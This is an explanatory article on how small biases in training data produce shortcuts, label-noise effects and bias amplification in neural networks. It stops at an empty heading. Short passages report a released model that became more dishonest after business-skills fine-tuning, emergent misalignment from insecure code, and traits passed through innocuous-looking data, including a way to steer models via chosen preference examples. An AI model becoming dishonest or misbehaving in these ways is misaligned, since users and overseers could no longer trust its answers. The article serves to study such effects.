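# How small biases in training data can produce large, hard-to-predict changes in deep learning systems

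## What is a small bias in training data, and when is its effect hard to predict?

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence, including programs that sort photographs and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers collect examples of a task instead of writing rules for it, and an automatic procedure adjusts a large mathematical function, called a neural network, until its outputs fit the examples. A bias in training data is any way in which the examples misrepresent the task. It can be a social prejudice, or a date stamp that happens to appear in the corner of only some photographs. Many such biases have no visible effect, but some change a system's behaviour a great deal, and engineers have trouble predicting which ones will.

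### Training, step by step

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight, and the weights together determine the network's output for any input. During training, an algorithm adjusts these weights when the network makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

Take a network that has to tell dogs from cats. Each training example is a photograph $x_i$ together with the right answer $y_i$, its label. The network, with weights $\theta$, gives a probability to each possible answer. A formula called the loss then turns the network's error into a number, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If the network gave "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the animal is a dog, the loss is about 0.1. If it gave "dog" only 0.01,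 the loss is 4.6. Training tries to lower the average over all $n$ examples:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

To do so, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight grew slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, and a training run takes many thousands of steps.

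The gradient depends on the photographs and their labels, and nothing in these formulas refers to dogs, so the network can learn to use any feature of the picture that lowers the average loss, such as the shape of an ear or the colour of a carpet. Chance also affects the result, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Programmers fix both with a number called the seed, which lets them repeat a run.

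### How a language model becomes an assistant

A language model goes through the same procedure, with text in place of photographs. In the first stage, pretraining, the "right answer" is simply the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a document that somebody has already written. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right],$$

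that is, the model should give a high probability to each token $x_t$ in light of the tokens before it. This is the loss from above with the sign reversed, so training now pushes it up.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, in this case instructions with good example answers. Developers then use preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same question with the better one marked. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.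 Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. For mathematics and programming, developers can also reward answers that are correct.

The stages differ enormously in size. The Allen Institute for AI published all the data for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, but 2,152,112 prompts for fine-tuning, 259,922 for preference training and roughly 100,000 for reinforcement learning. Commercial developers disclose less. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5, the training mix combined public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and the company also has workers choose between answers. Any of these sources can introduce a flaw.

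### Four kinds of flaw

Statisticians think of a dataset as a sample from a larger population of possible examples, called the training distribution. The example of the dogs and cats shows how such a sample can go wrong.

Suppose that nearly all the dogs in the training photographs stand outdoors and nearly all the cats lie indoors. The pictures are genuine and correctly labelled. The correlation between animal and setting partly reflects how people keep pets, but it is much stronger in the photographs than in life. A network can therefore get most answers right by looking at the background. The background is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Many shortcuts have innocent origins. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points out that cows in photographs tend to stand on grass because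 cows graze.

Label noise is a different problem, in which the labels themselves are wrong. A worker might mislabel one photograph in fifty at random. Or the worker might label every small dog with pointed ears as a cat, and these errors form a pattern that the network can learn.

A sampling artefact comes from the way somebody collected or combined the examples. If the dog pictures in a dataset came from a shelter whose camera prints the date in the corner, and the cat pictures came from a website, a printed date goes with dogs in that dataset but nowhere else. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others. Murray, Qi and colleagues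 (2026) observe in *Chunky Post-Training* that if the prompts in a coding dataset use unusually formal vocabulary, a model may learn that formal language signals a request for code.

The remaining kind of bias is not visible in any single example. Suppose a company has a chatbot write 100,000 answers about cooking, under a hidden instruction to adore a certain football club, and then deletes every answer that mentions football. Someone checking the remaining answers one by one would find nothing wrong with them, but the word "also" might appear slightly more often across them than it otherwise would. Researchers have found that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that do not mention it, which they call subliminal learning.

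These kinds overlap. For example, the date stamp is a sampling artefact, and a network that relies on it is using a shortcut. But finding each kind takes a different search. An inspector could find the outdoor dogs by looking through the pictures, and the wrong labels by rechecking them. Only someone who knows where the pictures came from would understand the date stamp, and the surplus of "also" is visible only in statistics for the whole collection.

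### What "small" can mean

People who call a flaw small may mean that it involves few examples. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built thousands of datasets of about 150 prompts and answers each. Fine-tuning a small language model on any one of these datasets increased the rate of some unwanted behaviour, though the increase was often modest in absolute terms. Each dataset had few examples, but they made up all of the fine-tuning data.

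The flaw was therefore not small as a fraction of the training data. The same 150 examples would make up about one part in 14,000 of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, and it is unclear from the experiment whether they would still have an effect there. A flaw can also be small as a fraction but large in count. One that affects a tenth of a percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data covers nearly six billion tokens. A claim that "a tiny amount of data" changed a model is hard to interpret without knowing whether the count or the fraction was tiny.

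A flaw can also be small because each example carries it only faintly, even if every example carries it. Suppose "also" appears in 51% of the football lover's recipes and in 50% of ordinary ones. Among 100 recipes, the expected surplus is one recipe, while chance moves the count by about five ($\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}$, the standard deviation), so no reader could notice the difference. Among all 100,000, the expected surplus is 1,000 and the standard deviation is only about 158. The surplus grows in proportion to the number of examples and the noise only with its square root, so a difference that is invisible in a handful of examples becomes unmistakable in a large dataset. Training combines gradients from the entire dataset and can pick up such a difference. Ye and colleagues describe an existing method that uses this effect by selecting examples from a preference dataset according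 to how each one correlates with a target concept. The correlations add up to a large effect.

### What "hard to predict" can mean

An effect can be hard to predict because the data look harmless. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on a dataset about business skills, and it became clear only after release that this dataset had increased dishonesty. Ye and colleagues, who cite the case, stress that the material looked like ordinary post-training data unrelated to honesty. Developers cannot check for every problem that such data might conceivably cause.

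An effect can also be hard to predict because it appears outside the domain that the training data cover, which Ye and colleagues call a side effect. Models fine-tuned on outdated names of birds began to answer as if it were the 19th century. Fine-tuning on computer code with security holes made models behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, a result known as emergent misalignment. Automated judges rated that code far less natural than real post-training data, so a careful reader might well have objected to it. But the reader would presumably have predicted only that the models would write insecure programs, not that they would behave badly in other conversations. Side effects can occur whether or not the data look suspicious, and suspicious-looking data do not always cause them.

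An effect can also be unpredictable because the same training recipe can give different results. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, report image classifiers that differed only in their seed and scored practically the same on the standard test, but performed differently on blurred or pixelated pictures. They use "underspecification" to mean that training leaves such behaviour undetermined. Ye and colleagues also found that fine-tuning again on some of their datasets did not reproduce the side effect. A better theory or a more attentive reader might in principle foresee the effect of the bird names, but when the outcome depends on the seed, we can predict at most its probability from the data.

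### Why the usual test misses the problem

Before release, developers usually test a network by setting some examples aside at random, training on the rest, and measuring how often the network is right on the held-out examples. This is an in-distribution test, since the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training data. It can detect that a network has merely memorised its training examples, but it cannot detect a bias that the held-out examples share.

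In the pet example, there might be 10,000 training photographs, half of dogs and half of cats. In 99% of them, the setting matches the animal, with dogs outdoors and cats indoors. A network that ignores the animal and goes by the setting therefore gets 99% of the training photographs right. This is more than a network that looks at the animal and gets 97% of all photographs right, wherever they were taken.

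| Test photographs | Setting matches animal | Network that uses only the setting | Network that uses the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the same collection | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Animals in random settings | 50% | 50% | 97% |
| Dogs indoors, cats outdoors | 0% | 0% | 97% |

A developer who had only the top row would choose the wrong network, and the training loss would not help either. Guessing between two equally likely answers gives an average loss of 0.693. A network that always gives a probability of 0.99 to the answer the background suggests has an average loss of 0.056, so using the background alone removes more than nine tenths of the loss.

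A larger test set from the same collection would only measure the misleading 99% accuracy more precisely. About 20 of the 2,000 held-out photographs show a dog indoors or a cat outdoors, and the network that relies on setting gets them all wrong. Anyone who looked at those 20 separately would see the fault at once, but to find them, someone has to suspect that the setting matters and record it for each photograph. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes that without such records, it is hard to tell whether a high-scoring model is robust or "right for the wrong reasons".

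Sometimes the training data lack even the 1%. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task by using shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing it on similar images could not show which rule it had learned. It had learned to use position, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing.

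The blind spot follows from the definition of a shortcut. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) splits the input into core features $x^c$, such as the animal, and spurious features $x^s$, such as the setting. The core features keep the same relation to the answer $y$ in training and in later use, while for the spurious ones

$$P_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y).$$

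An in-distribution test keeps the pairings found in the training data, so it cannot expose a shortcut that fails only when those pairings change. Exposing it takes a test that breaks them on purpose. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses both kinds of test on systems that act on verbal instructions and images. The ordinary test keeps the combinations of task and irrelevant visual cue that occurred in training. The second test pairs each instruction with a cue that accompanied a different task in training, and counts how often the system attempts the cue's task instead of the instructed one.

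Crossing works when the cue is already known. A side effect may have no cue to cross, so the developer has to guess which behaviour will change. Held-out exercises from a business-skills dataset measure only business skills, so a model could pass them all while becoming less honest in other settings.

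## Why do networks rely on weak but easy cues?

In the pet example, relying on the background made statistical sense because it was right more often than the other network's classifications based on the animal. But networks also rely on cues that are less accurate than others in the same picture. Accuracy cannot explain this, so researchers have studied how networks come to learn one cue before another.

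Animals also rely on unintended cues. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using the maze's colours, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. Comparative psychologists call this unintended cue learning, and its counterpart in machines is called shortcut learning. For example, standard image classifiers label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, because they rely on texture and largely ignore overall shape.

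*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the right label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. A background usually covers more pixels than the animal in front of it, so it is more available even if it is less predictive.

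### A worked example with two cues

Logistic regression is about the simplest classifier that learns by gradient descent, in effect a network with a single unit. Suppose that every example has a label $y$ of plus or minus 1 and two cues. The true cue has size 1 and is always right, so $x_1 = y$. The shortcut has size 3 and is right 90% of the time, so $x_2$ is $3y$ in nine examples out of ten and $-3y$ in the tenth. The model computes $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, answers with the sign of $f$, and gives the right answer a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-yf})$. With the usual loss, a training step is

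$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \cdot \text{average of } (1-p)\,y\,x.$$

Each example therefore pulls on the weights in proportion to $1-p$, the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer.

Both weights start at zero, so $p$ is one half for every example. The pull on the true cue's weight is $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, and the pull on the shortcut's weight is $0.5 \times (0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3) = 1.2$. After one step, the shortcut's weight is 2.4 times the true cue's. The model then multiplies each weight by its cue, so the shortcut's size affects the output as well as the gradient. The shortcut therefore contributes 7.2 times as much to the output as the true cue and determines the prediction wherever the two conflict. If both cues had size 1, the shortcut would contribute only 0.8 times as much after one step, and the true cue would have the larger effect from the start.

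With a step size of $\eta = 0.1$, training continues like this:

| Steps | Contribution of true cue | Contribution of shortcut | Training examples right | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 90% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.51 | 90% | 0.28 |
| 30 | 0.64 | 1.78 | 90% | 0.22 |
| 60 | 1.05 | 1.63 | 90% | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.48 | 1.45 | 100% | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 100% | 0.01 |

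For nearly a hundred steps, the model is wrong on every example where the cues conflict. The loss falls steadily throughout, by almost 60% in the first ten steps, so the loss curve doesn't reveal these errors. The shortcut stops growing near step 28. By then, $1-p$ is about 0.76 for a conflicting example and about 0.08 for an agreeing one, which offsets the conflicting examples being nine times rarer. Both groups strengthen the true cue, so it keeps growing and overtakes the shortcut just before step 100.

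The correction comes entirely from the training examples where the shortcut is wrong. Without them, the contributions would stay at 1 to 9 however long we trained. The shortcut would also still dominate if we stopped at step 50 or used strong enough weight decay, a common penalty that keeps weights small. If we add $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ to the loss, the shortcut dominates even at the end of training whenever $\lambda$ is above about 0.087, because the true cue needs a large weight to dominate and the shortcut does not.

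### Gradient starvation

The shortcut also slows the learning of the true cue. After ten steps, an agreeing example pulls on the weights with a strength of 0.14 instead of the initial 0.5, because the network already classifies it correctly using the shortcut. Without the shortcut in the data, the true cue's contribution would have reached about 2.2 by step 100 instead of 1.48. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect, in a setting where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

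Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a definition. Each feature $j$ has a strength $s_j$ in the training data, and the trained network has a response $z_j^*$ to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger weakens the final response to feature 2:

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0.$$

They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength are coupled in training, under the same kind of loss as above. The proof covers very wide networks, whose output is almost a linear function of their weights.

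In their demonstration, a small change in data had a large effect. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. In one version, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, which opened a gap of 0.1 between the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Its training loss was close to zero and its confidence was high, but the boundary ran very near the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies for overfitting all failed to restore the curve.

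Replacing weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs did bring it back, presumably because the network could no longer become extremely confident through one feature. But starvation is not always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that ignoring the weaker cues can prevent overfitting if the dominant cue still holds when people use the system.

### When exceptions in the data do not help

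The logistic model recovered because one example in ten contradicted the shortcut. A large network can fail to recover even when its training data contains such exceptions. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets with cues of measurable simplicity. They counted how many straight pieces a boundary needs to make the best use of each cue. One cue needed a single piece and was right 95% of the time. The others were right 100% of the time, but each arranged the two classes in seven alternating bands, so a boundary needed several pieces to separate them.

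Networks trained without the simple cue learned the banded cues and got every test example right. When the simple cue was included, test accuracy fell to between 94% and 95%. Shuffling the simple cue among the examples, so that it no longer predicted the label, reduced these networks' accuracy to 50%, which is chance level. They had therefore ignored all the perfect cues, and an extensive search over training settings did not change this. A preference for simple rules (simplicity bias) often helps networks to generalise, but here it reduced accuracy even on an in-distribution test.

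The networks' accuracy on the training data was between 98% and nearly 100%, so they had evidently fitted most of the examples where the simple cue fails, presumably by memorising them individually. Once a network has memorised an example, that example no longer moves it towards a better cue. The logistic model has only two weights, too few to memorise examples, so it could fit such exceptions only by using the true cue.

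The same researchers joined pairs of pictures, placing a handwritten 0 above a car in one class and a handwritten 1 above a truck in the other. Four standard image networks used only the digit to tell the classes apart, although one could distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when those pictures were its only cue.

Hermann and colleagues varied how predictive a cue was separately from how available it was. They generated 3,200 training examples with a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut, and multiplied the shortcut's values to make it more available. Since both cues were imperfect, even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so they measured how far a network's reliance on it exceeded the ideal. Linear models stayed close to the ideal, as the logistic model eventually does. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer relied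 on the shortcut too much, and deeper networks did so more. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available than the core cue, the nonlinear networks preferred it even though it was less predictive.

Their mathematical analysis gives a rule for the trade-off. Let $a$ be a cue's availability and $\mu$ a number that grows with its predictivity. A simple nonlinear network leans towards the first of two cues when

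$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 > a_2^2\mu_2^2.$$

By this rule, a cue that is right 85% of the time outweighs one that is right 90% of the time once it is about 1.24 times as available. A cue that is right 60% of the time must be about five times as available to do so. In the experiments on depth, the shortcut was 64 times as available. The rule rests on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

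Experiments with images gave similar results. When the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the label, an 18-layer image network favoured the larger shape, even if its colour was the less reliable cue. In photographs of birds, networks relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the label. Shrinking the background or removing its colour reduced this reliance and made the networks better at recognising birds in the wrong setting, even though the background predicted the label as well as before.

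The extreme results come mostly from artificial data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work used partly synthetic images because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They define simplicity bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that researchers still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut. It defines a shortcut only relative to another feature, much as Hermann and colleagues compare two cues. The basic mechanism seems to me well established in controlled experiments, but engineers cannot yet use it to predict which of the many features in a real photograph a network will rely on.

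### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

A network can also exaggerate a bias when it has to choose a single answer. Suppose two thirds of the cooks in a set of training photographs are women, and a new photograph is too blurred to show who is cooking. A model that has learned the proportions correctly gives "woman" a probability of two thirds. If it must choose the more likely answer, it will therefore choose "woman" for every blurred photograph, an effect researchers call bias amplification. Answering at random in the proportions of the data would preserve the two-thirds share, but it would be right only 56% of the time instead of 67%.

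Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how the effect depends on the evidence. In their model, the features follow a bell curve for each class, and $D$ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If a share $p$ of the examples belongs to the majority, the most accurate possible classifier predicts the majority class with frequency

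$$1-(1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta+\tfrac{D}{2}\right)-p\,\Phi\!\left(\beta-\tfrac{D}{2}\right), \qquad \beta=-\tfrac{1}{D}\ln\tfrac{p}{1-p},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a two-thirds majority, the formula gives these values:

| Distance $D$ between the classes | Share of predictions for the majority | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 68% |
| 1 | 78% | 73% |
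| 2 | 69% | 86% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |

An ideal classifier turns a two-thirds majority into a near-certain prediction only when the evidence is weak. It does not amplify when the evidence is strong or the classes are equal in size.

In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao, Wang and colleagues used about 60,000 photographs of people doing 212 activities, and trained a model to label both the activity and the person doing it. For each activity, they compared the share of men in the training data with the share in the model's predictions on new photographs. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training data and 16% in the predictions. For serving, the share of men fell from 40% to 12%.

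The average effect was much smaller than in these cases. Bias grew by an average of 5 percentage points, and only 45.75% of the activities showed amplification. In a second dataset, with 66 kinds of object, the average was 3.6 points and about two thirds of the objects showed amplification. Bias tended to grow more for activities and objects that were strongly biased to begin with. Zhao and colleagues then forced the model to keep its overall gender ratios near those of the training data. This cut the amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects with almost no loss of accuracy, so much of the amplification was not necessary for accurate predictions.

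*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found that this measure mixes different types of amplification and does not account for how common each group is. It proposed an improved measure, which *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) used in a more controlled experiment. The researchers randomly divided the categories of standard image collections into two classes and inverted the colours of some pictures to create two groups. This let them set exactly how well inversion predicted the class.

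Networks did not amplify bias when inversion carried no information about the class, or when it predicted the class perfectly, since a complete bias cannot grow. They consistently amplified it between these extremes. The effect was smaller with very large training sets and with very small ones, perhaps because networks trained on very small sets failed to learn the bias in the first place.

One of these experiments closely resembles the example with two cues. Inversion was easy to see and indicated the right class 80% of the time. The networks quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted this pattern, while their accuracy on the exceptions started very low and rose slowly. Amplification was therefore strongest early in training and then declined. It also depended on whether inversion or the content of the picture was easier to recognise. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that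 the networks had to recognise inversion and content was the misleading cue, the networks at first reduced the bias.

The problem can occur even with balanced data. Leino and colleagues showed that gradient descent overestimates the importance of weak features when training data are scarce. If more of these features point to one class than to the other, the model predicts that class too often, even if both are equally common. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can also perform worse on one group than another because that group's examples are more complex for it, even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) derives conditions for both bias amplification and its reverse, and its predictions matched experiments over 25 random seeds.

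### Chest X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia detector that learned to recognise hospitals. The researchers used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans but only 1.2% of the NIH scans. The researchers scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

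A network trained on scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two places, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Much of the first score could be reached without medical information, since ranking the scans by hospital alone, without looking at them, scored 0.861. When tested on scans from only one hospital, the network scored 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH, because knowing the hospital no longer helped.

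To test this explanation, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from either hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, and only its distribution between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | Score on the same two hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
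| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Training on the balanced set gave the worst result on the ordinary test but the best in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 scans there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the two tests was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets and absent for the balanced one. Removing the metal token that marks left and right on a scan would not have solved the problem. A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and for NIH scans, most small regions of the image were each enough to identify the source.

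Early COVID-19 detectors had an even more available shortcut. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that developers had often taken all their positive scans from one source and all the negative ones from another. Any systematic difference between the sources then predicted the disease perfectly, as in the version of the two-cue example that training never corrects. The researchers rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive scans, many of them cut out of scientific publications, and 112,120 negative scans from the NIH. Their network lost half its predictive performance on scans from other hospitals.

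The researchers also tested the cue directly by swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative scan. The network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative scan rose about a millionfold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Simpler models had the same trouble with new hospitals, and so did networks trained on positive and negative scans from a single region of Spain, a dataset the researchers had expected to be safer.

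A test at another hospital can miss a shortcut present at both hospitals. In these data, patients with COVID-19 were positioned differently from other patients in both collections, so a network that used position would have kept part of its score for the wrong reason.

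## When does label noise matter?

Every wrong label pushes a network's weights in a wrong direction, but the number of wrong labels matters less than whether they are wrong in the same way.

### Why random errors cancel

Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes, and someone replaces a fraction $r$ of the labels with labels drawn at random from all ten. Among the pictures of any one class, the true label then has a share of $1-r+r/10$, and each wrong label $r/10$. At $r=0.6$ these shares are 46% and 6%, and the true label stays the most common at any rate below 100%. If a network cannot tell the pictures of a class apart, its loss is lowest when it gives each label a probability equal to that label's share, so its most probable answer is still right.

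Now suppose that all labels are correct except in one subgroup, such as small dogs with pointed ears, which makes up 1% of the data. If 60% of these dogs are labelled "cat", a network that recognises the subgroup gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and answers "cat" for all of them. Only 0.6% of all labels are wrong, compared with 54% in the random case. On an in-distribution test, this network scores 0.2 percentage points higher overall than one that classifies the dogs correctly, because it matches 60% of the held-out labels in the subgroup and the correct network matches only 40%.

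The gradient shows how this comes about. On average, the pull on each class is its share of the labels minus the probability that the network currently gives it. An untrained network gives every class 0.1:

| Labels | Pull towards true class | Pull towards "cat" (wrong) | Pull on each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 60% replaced at random | 0.36 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
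| 60% changed to "cat" | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

Random replacement makes every pull 40% as strong but leaves the direction unchanged. Patterned errors change the direction.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as less than $(K-1)/K$ of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes, where $K$ is the number of classes. The limit is 90% for ten classes but only 50% for two, because all the errors for a given class then have the same wrong label.

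### Experiments with random labels

Real networks have limited data and can memorise it. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million weights still got 100% of its training examples right. The labels followed no rule, so it must have memorised them. It got 9.8% of new photographs right, which is chance level, while the same network trained on the true labels got 86%. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, another network memorised 95.2% of the random labels.

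A perfect fit to the training data is no evidence that the labels are right. When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the labels, the networks still fitted the training data perfectly, but their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

A network can memorise wrong answers and still learn the rule. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models trained on additions that included some wrong sums, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to add, then memorised the wrong sums. By the end of training, they reproduced nearly all the wrong sums and still solved nearly all new additions correctly.

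In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept the number of correctly labelled examples fixed and added randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, about 11% of the labels on a set of handwritten digits were right, compared with 10% by chance. Their best network still recognised 91% of new digits. With ten random labels per correct one, a network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels does more harm than adding wrong ones, which partly explains why Zhang and colleagues, who replaced correct labels with random ones, had seen more damage.

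Networks still need more correct labels when there is more noise. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. Larger batches helped, presumably because the effects of random labels cancel better in a larger batch.

The same researchers also concentrated the errors on particular wrong classes. With 20 noisy labels per correct one, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one, as expected from the arithmetic above. But the errors they added depended only on the class, not on the individual picture, so the experiment did not test the effect of mislabelling a subgroup within a class.

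With only two classes, label noise does harm at lower rates. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned language models to classify reviews as positive or negative. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-0.5B, a small model, from 94% to 91%. Flipping 40% lowered it to 58%, although most labels were still correct. The larger Llama-2-7B still reached 85% with 40% of the labels flipped. Typing errors in the reviews made almost no difference. The paper also cites earlier work in which the language model BERT withstood artificial noise but did much worse with realistic errors that depended on the example.

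### Stable training on a biased signal

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, compared random and patterned flaws in a single set-up and asked whether stable training can hide the damage. They trained an 18-layer image network on clean CIFAR-10 data for 30 epochs (passes through the data) and then on flawed data for 10 to 50 more. All but one of the flaws affected only the automobile class. The table gives the average accuracy on clean test pictures of automobiles over five seeds:

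| Flaw in the training data | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 30 epochs | 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the automobile labels flipped at random | 92% | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| Random visual noise on automobiles | 91% | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Faint square in the corner of automobile pictures | 78% | 62% | 58% | 62% |
| Half of the automobile labels flipped to match the network's confusions | 50% | 24% | 40% | 23% |
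| Least certain pictures of all classes relabelled with the network's own answers | 94% | 91% | 93% | 92% |

Both kinds of flip affected about 5% of all labels, but only one did serious harm. In the harmful version, the new label was the wrong class that the network considered most likely. The errors were therefore concentrated in whichever class the network confused with automobiles. Moving half the automobile labels to a single other class is at the tipping point in the arithmetic above, which may be why the results varied so much between seeds, with standard deviations of 19 to 33 percentage points.

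The square left every label correct but gave the network a shortcut that was missing from the test pictures. The self-relabelling in the last row affected between 36% and 70% of the training set with little loss of accuracy, presumably because most of the network's answers were right. Feeding a model's output back into its own training data is therefore not always harmful.

The training loss gave little warning. It kept falling with the square, and with the harmful flips it rose briefly and then fell again. The paper includes a proof for a simple case in which the loss $L$ has a single lowest point. If a flaw adds a constant push $b$ to every gradient, training settles where

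$$\nabla L(\theta) + b = 0.$$

When labels are biased, the gradient of the training loss, $\nabla L(\theta)$, is usually not zero at the true optimum. Training therefore settles somewhere else, just as smoothly as it would with correct labels.

The researchers found the same pattern in a language model with seven billion weights, which they fine-tuned on mathematics problems. They multiplied the final answer by 1.25 in every problem that mentioned percentages, ratios or fractions. These problems made up 40% of the training examples, so the flaw was not small. The loss fell from 0.237 to 0.007, while accuracy on these problems fell from 67% to about 6%. Accuracy on other problems fell only from 77% to about 70%, so the harm stayed mostly within the mislabelled group. However, wrong answers in some other fine-tuning datasets have caused much broader misbehaviour.

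A few well-chosen examples greatly reduced the square's effect. At first, adding the square to pictures of other objects changed 34% of the network's predictions. The researchers then continued training with 50 extra examples, about half of which were correctly labelled pictures of other objects with the square added. This lowered the figure to 10%, while using the same pictures without the square lowered it only to about 25%. However, choosing these examples required knowing about the square in advance.

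### Confident learning

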